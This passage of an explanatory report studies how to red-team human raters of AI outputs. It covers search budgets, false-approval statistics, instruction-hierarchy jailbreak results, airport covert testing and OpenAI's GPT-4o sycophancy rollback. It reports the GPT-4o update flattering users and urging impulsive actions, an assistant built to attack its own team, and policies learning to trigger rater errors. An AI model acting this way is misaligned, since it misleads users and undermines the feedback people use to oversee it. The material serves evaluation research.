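*IH-Challenge* (2026) tests models instead of raters, but it shows how to report attack results along with the effort involved. In the study, 127 remote workers attacked AI models' instruction hierarchy, the rules about which instructions take priority when they conflict, and refined their attacks as they went. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. Against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, the workers succeeded on 36% of tasks, averaging 33 attempts per task. Only about 1.5% of individual attempts worked, so a test with one attempt per task would have made the model look nearly secure. Against a version trained for more robustness, they succeeded on 12% of tasks, despite averaging 52 attempts per task.

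The tester's effort can also change which rater looks better. Rater A from the earlier example catches more ordinary mistakes than rater B, but she approves 90% of tailored errors, while B approves 30%. A tester could draw some wrong answers from the starting model and show each rater only the one whose style she is most likely to approve.

| Wrong answers to choose from | Rater A's false-approval rate | Rater B's false-approval rate |
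|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 42% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 30% |

With only one answer to choose from, the tester can't search, so the rates are the same as on an ordinary gold set. With 18 or more, A is the easier rater to fool. A developer who plotted these rates against the budget would see the lines cross, which a test at a single budget can't show. The tester in this example already knows which style works best. A tester who had to learn this by trial and error would need more attempts to reach the same rates.

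B's line flattens near 30% because she has no weakness worse than that. In a real probe, a flat line could also mean the tester has run out of ideas.

### Setting up a probe

A red-team test needs tasks with verifiable answers, such as programs with thorough test suites or questions that experts have settled without a time limit. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a rater's approval was a mistake. The tester should get credit only for wrong answers that raters approve, because a tester credited for every approval can succeed by giving correct answers.

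The developer sets the search budget in advance, as a number of attempts, hours of work or an amount of computation. Search raters judge the tester's attempts along the way. When the budget runs out, the tester gives the most successful outputs to held-out raters, who have seen none of them before. Only the held-out raters' approvals count toward the result, because some outputs will have fooled the search raters by luck. As with adversarial gold items, the developer mixes in correct answers of a similar style. To plot the result against the budget, the tester can hand over outputs at several points, such as after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with different held-out raters each time.

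At three minutes per judgment, 1,000 attempts take the search raters 50 hours. A tester could search much faster against a reward model, but would then find many weaknesses that people don't share.

The developer has to keep the test separate from training. If the raters' mistaken approvals enter the reward model's training data, the policy will learn to cause the errors the test was meant to find. When the tester is a model, the developer also has to keep it and its outputs away from users.

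Raters should agree beforehand to take tests that include deliberately misleading answers, and they shouldn't lose pay for missing one. Agreeing may make them more suspicious than usual, so the developer could ask for consent when hiring them and run the test weeks later without notice. Afterwards the developer tells them which answers were false and why, partly so that nobody goes on believing an invented claim. Once the raters have been told, the developer can't fairly test them on the same kind of answer again.

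### Reading successes and failures

If held-out raters keep approving a wrong answer, the developer has an example of a weakness in those raters. A single approval is weaker evidence, because raters also make random slips. Suppose raters approve 7% of ordinary wrong answers. Random slips would lead at least six of ten held-out raters to approve the same wrong answer only about once in 50,000 times.

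A failed search is weaker evidence. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and gets no false approvals. If the true rate is q, the probability of this is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰,

which is 5% when q is about 3%. As with 100 gold items, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%, but only for this tester, searching with this budget. A more skilled tester might fool the same raters half the time.

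The attempts may not be independent either. If they consist of ten variations on each of ten ideas, raters who see through one variation will probably see through the other nine on the same idea. At worst, the probe amounts to only ten independent attempts, which raises the limit from 3% to 26%. Using a model as the tester may make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training could make AI outputs more correlated than human work.

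Training also tries far more answers than a probe does. Suppose raters would reliably approve one in every 10,000 of the wrong answers a policy might give. A tester who tried 100 of these wrong answers at random would miss the weakness 99% of the time. A training run that scored 1.2 million of them would find about 120 that raters approve. A skilled tester does better than random sampling, but nobody knows by how much.

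A stronger search could get raters to approve wrong answers at least as often as the most successful tester does. That tester's rate doesn't predict what ordinary training will do, because a policy in training can also win approval with correct answers.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this kind of probe on people who rate AI outputs. Wen and colleagues came close, but they measured false approvals only before and after training, not at a series of budgets.

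Musaffar et al. (2026), in *Learning to Lie*, built an AI assistant that attacks the team it works with. The assistant planned its attacks using a model of how each team member's influence changes over time. They also tested whether language models were more robust than people. According to the paper's 2025 version, the attacks damaged both human-AI teams and teams of language models. But the members of these teams were deciding how much to trust one another, while a rater judges separate outputs and may not know which model wrote them.

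*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists systematic error in the human judgments used for training as an open problem, along with the question of how to design evaluation pipelines that reduce errors from causes such as limited attention and cognitive biases.

### Planted threats and covert tests at airports

Airport security has long used planted images and covert tests. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds an image of a gun, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows her whether the threat was a planted image. TIP images work much like gold items. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold. In a covert test, a tester tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint.

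In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues measured how far threat image projection (TIP) results agreed with covert test results for the same screeners at one European airport. They used about 1.2 million TIP results from July 2015 to June 2019 and 1,184 covert tests of roughly 470 screeners.

Screeners who caught more TIP images also caught more smuggled items. The odds of passing a covert test were about 46% higher for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average, so these odds imply a pass rate of about 85% for a screener one standard deviation above the mean TIP score and 72% for a screener one standard deviation below it.

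TIP scores were a worse guide to how many real items a screener would catch. Detection rates were higher on TIP than in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of real threats. The difficulty of the covert test mattered far more than the TIP score. Compared with the easiest tests, the odds of catching an item were 66% lower in medium tests and 88% lower in the hardest. So a screener who catches 90% of items in the easiest tests would catch about 75% in the medium ones and 52% in the hardest. To do as well in the hardest tests as in the easiest, she would need a TIP score more than five standard deviations higher. However, the airport's team reassessed the difficulty of each test afterward, so a miss may have led them to call a test hard.

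These findings fit the suggestion that gold-set accuracy could predict which raters are harder to fool without predicting how often they will be fooled. Earlier evidence was less clear. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert results in one dataset in 2017 and none in another.

The link was also easier to detect because each screener had judged an average of 1,072 TIP images. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that comes from real differences and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test k times as long will have reliability

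kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Buser and colleagues found that this formula matched their data well. In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. Under the formula, 20 images would have given about 0.33, so chance would have accounted for two thirds of the variation in screeners' scores. Reliability could differ for raters, but a 20-item gold set may well have the same problem.

Over the four years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled to 189. Average TIP scores had risen, which left less room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

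The planted images had other faults that gold items can share. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample of TIP images for visual flaws. According to Buser and colleagues, the screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. The TIP data also recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would have had a perfect score.

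Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to notice rare targets, so one benefit of TIP's planted images is that they make threats less rare. The same effect could make a probe underestimate raters' false-approval rate. If half the answers in the probe are wrong, raters may be more alert than in ordinary work where one answer in 50 is wrong.

Covert testers at the European airport followed a set protocol and didn't search for each screener's weak points. *Covert Testing*, by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes something closer to such a search. When officers begin to catch the testers consistently, the testers start again with harder tests. TSA presents this as a way to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology, not to catch individual officers. An earlier TSA account describes unannounced tests, after which agents reveal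 what they did and discuss the results with the officers.

Covert tests can mislead too. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had found the results of one of its two covert testing programs unreliable, with pass rates that were probably too high. TSA then hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. A developer that tests its own raters has a similar reason to let outsiders repeat the tests.

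After analyzing several months of TIP data, TSA concluded in 2017 that TIP keeps screeners vigilant but is little help in deciding what to teach them, because the software inserts threat images at random. According to GAO, TSA chose to update its training using intelligence and covert tests, among other sources.

Results from covert tests vary widely. Screeners at the European airport missed about 21% of the items, while Police Magazine (2007) reported that screeners missed 75% in 70 tests at Los Angeles International and 60% in 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. The tests differed, but so did the airports, equipment and years, so testers' skill can't account for the whole gap. Still, readers would need to know how hard the tests were to interpret any of these rates.

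Planted checks may predict less about raters than about baggage screeners, because RLHF comes close to adjusting the outputs raters see based on thousands of their own earlier decisions. Smugglers may learn from one another, but no comparable process adjusts the contents of passengers' bags.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

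OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, the update's results were generally good on offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test areas such as math, coding and personality. In small A/B tests, which compare how users react to different versions, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, thought that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

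User feedback drove this case, not paid raters whom OpenAI had checked with gold items, so we can't tell from it whether raters with high gold scores would have approved the same responses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

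It does show how a model can pass a test that resembles its training. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. A model trained to win users' approval should do well on such a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the responses were good for users.

OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an early trial to users who want to give direct feedback. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

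Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts' impressions. The experts could explore the model freely, as red-team testers do, and some noticed a problem that the fixed tests had missed. But they were examining the model, not the people whose feedback had trained it, and they gave impressions rather than a rate. A test of the feedback itself could have measured how often users gave a thumbs-up to responses that endorsed a clear mistake.

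The experts' doubts also look more convincing in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about versions that caused no trouble. If such doubts were common, blocking every release that prompted them would have stopped good updates too.
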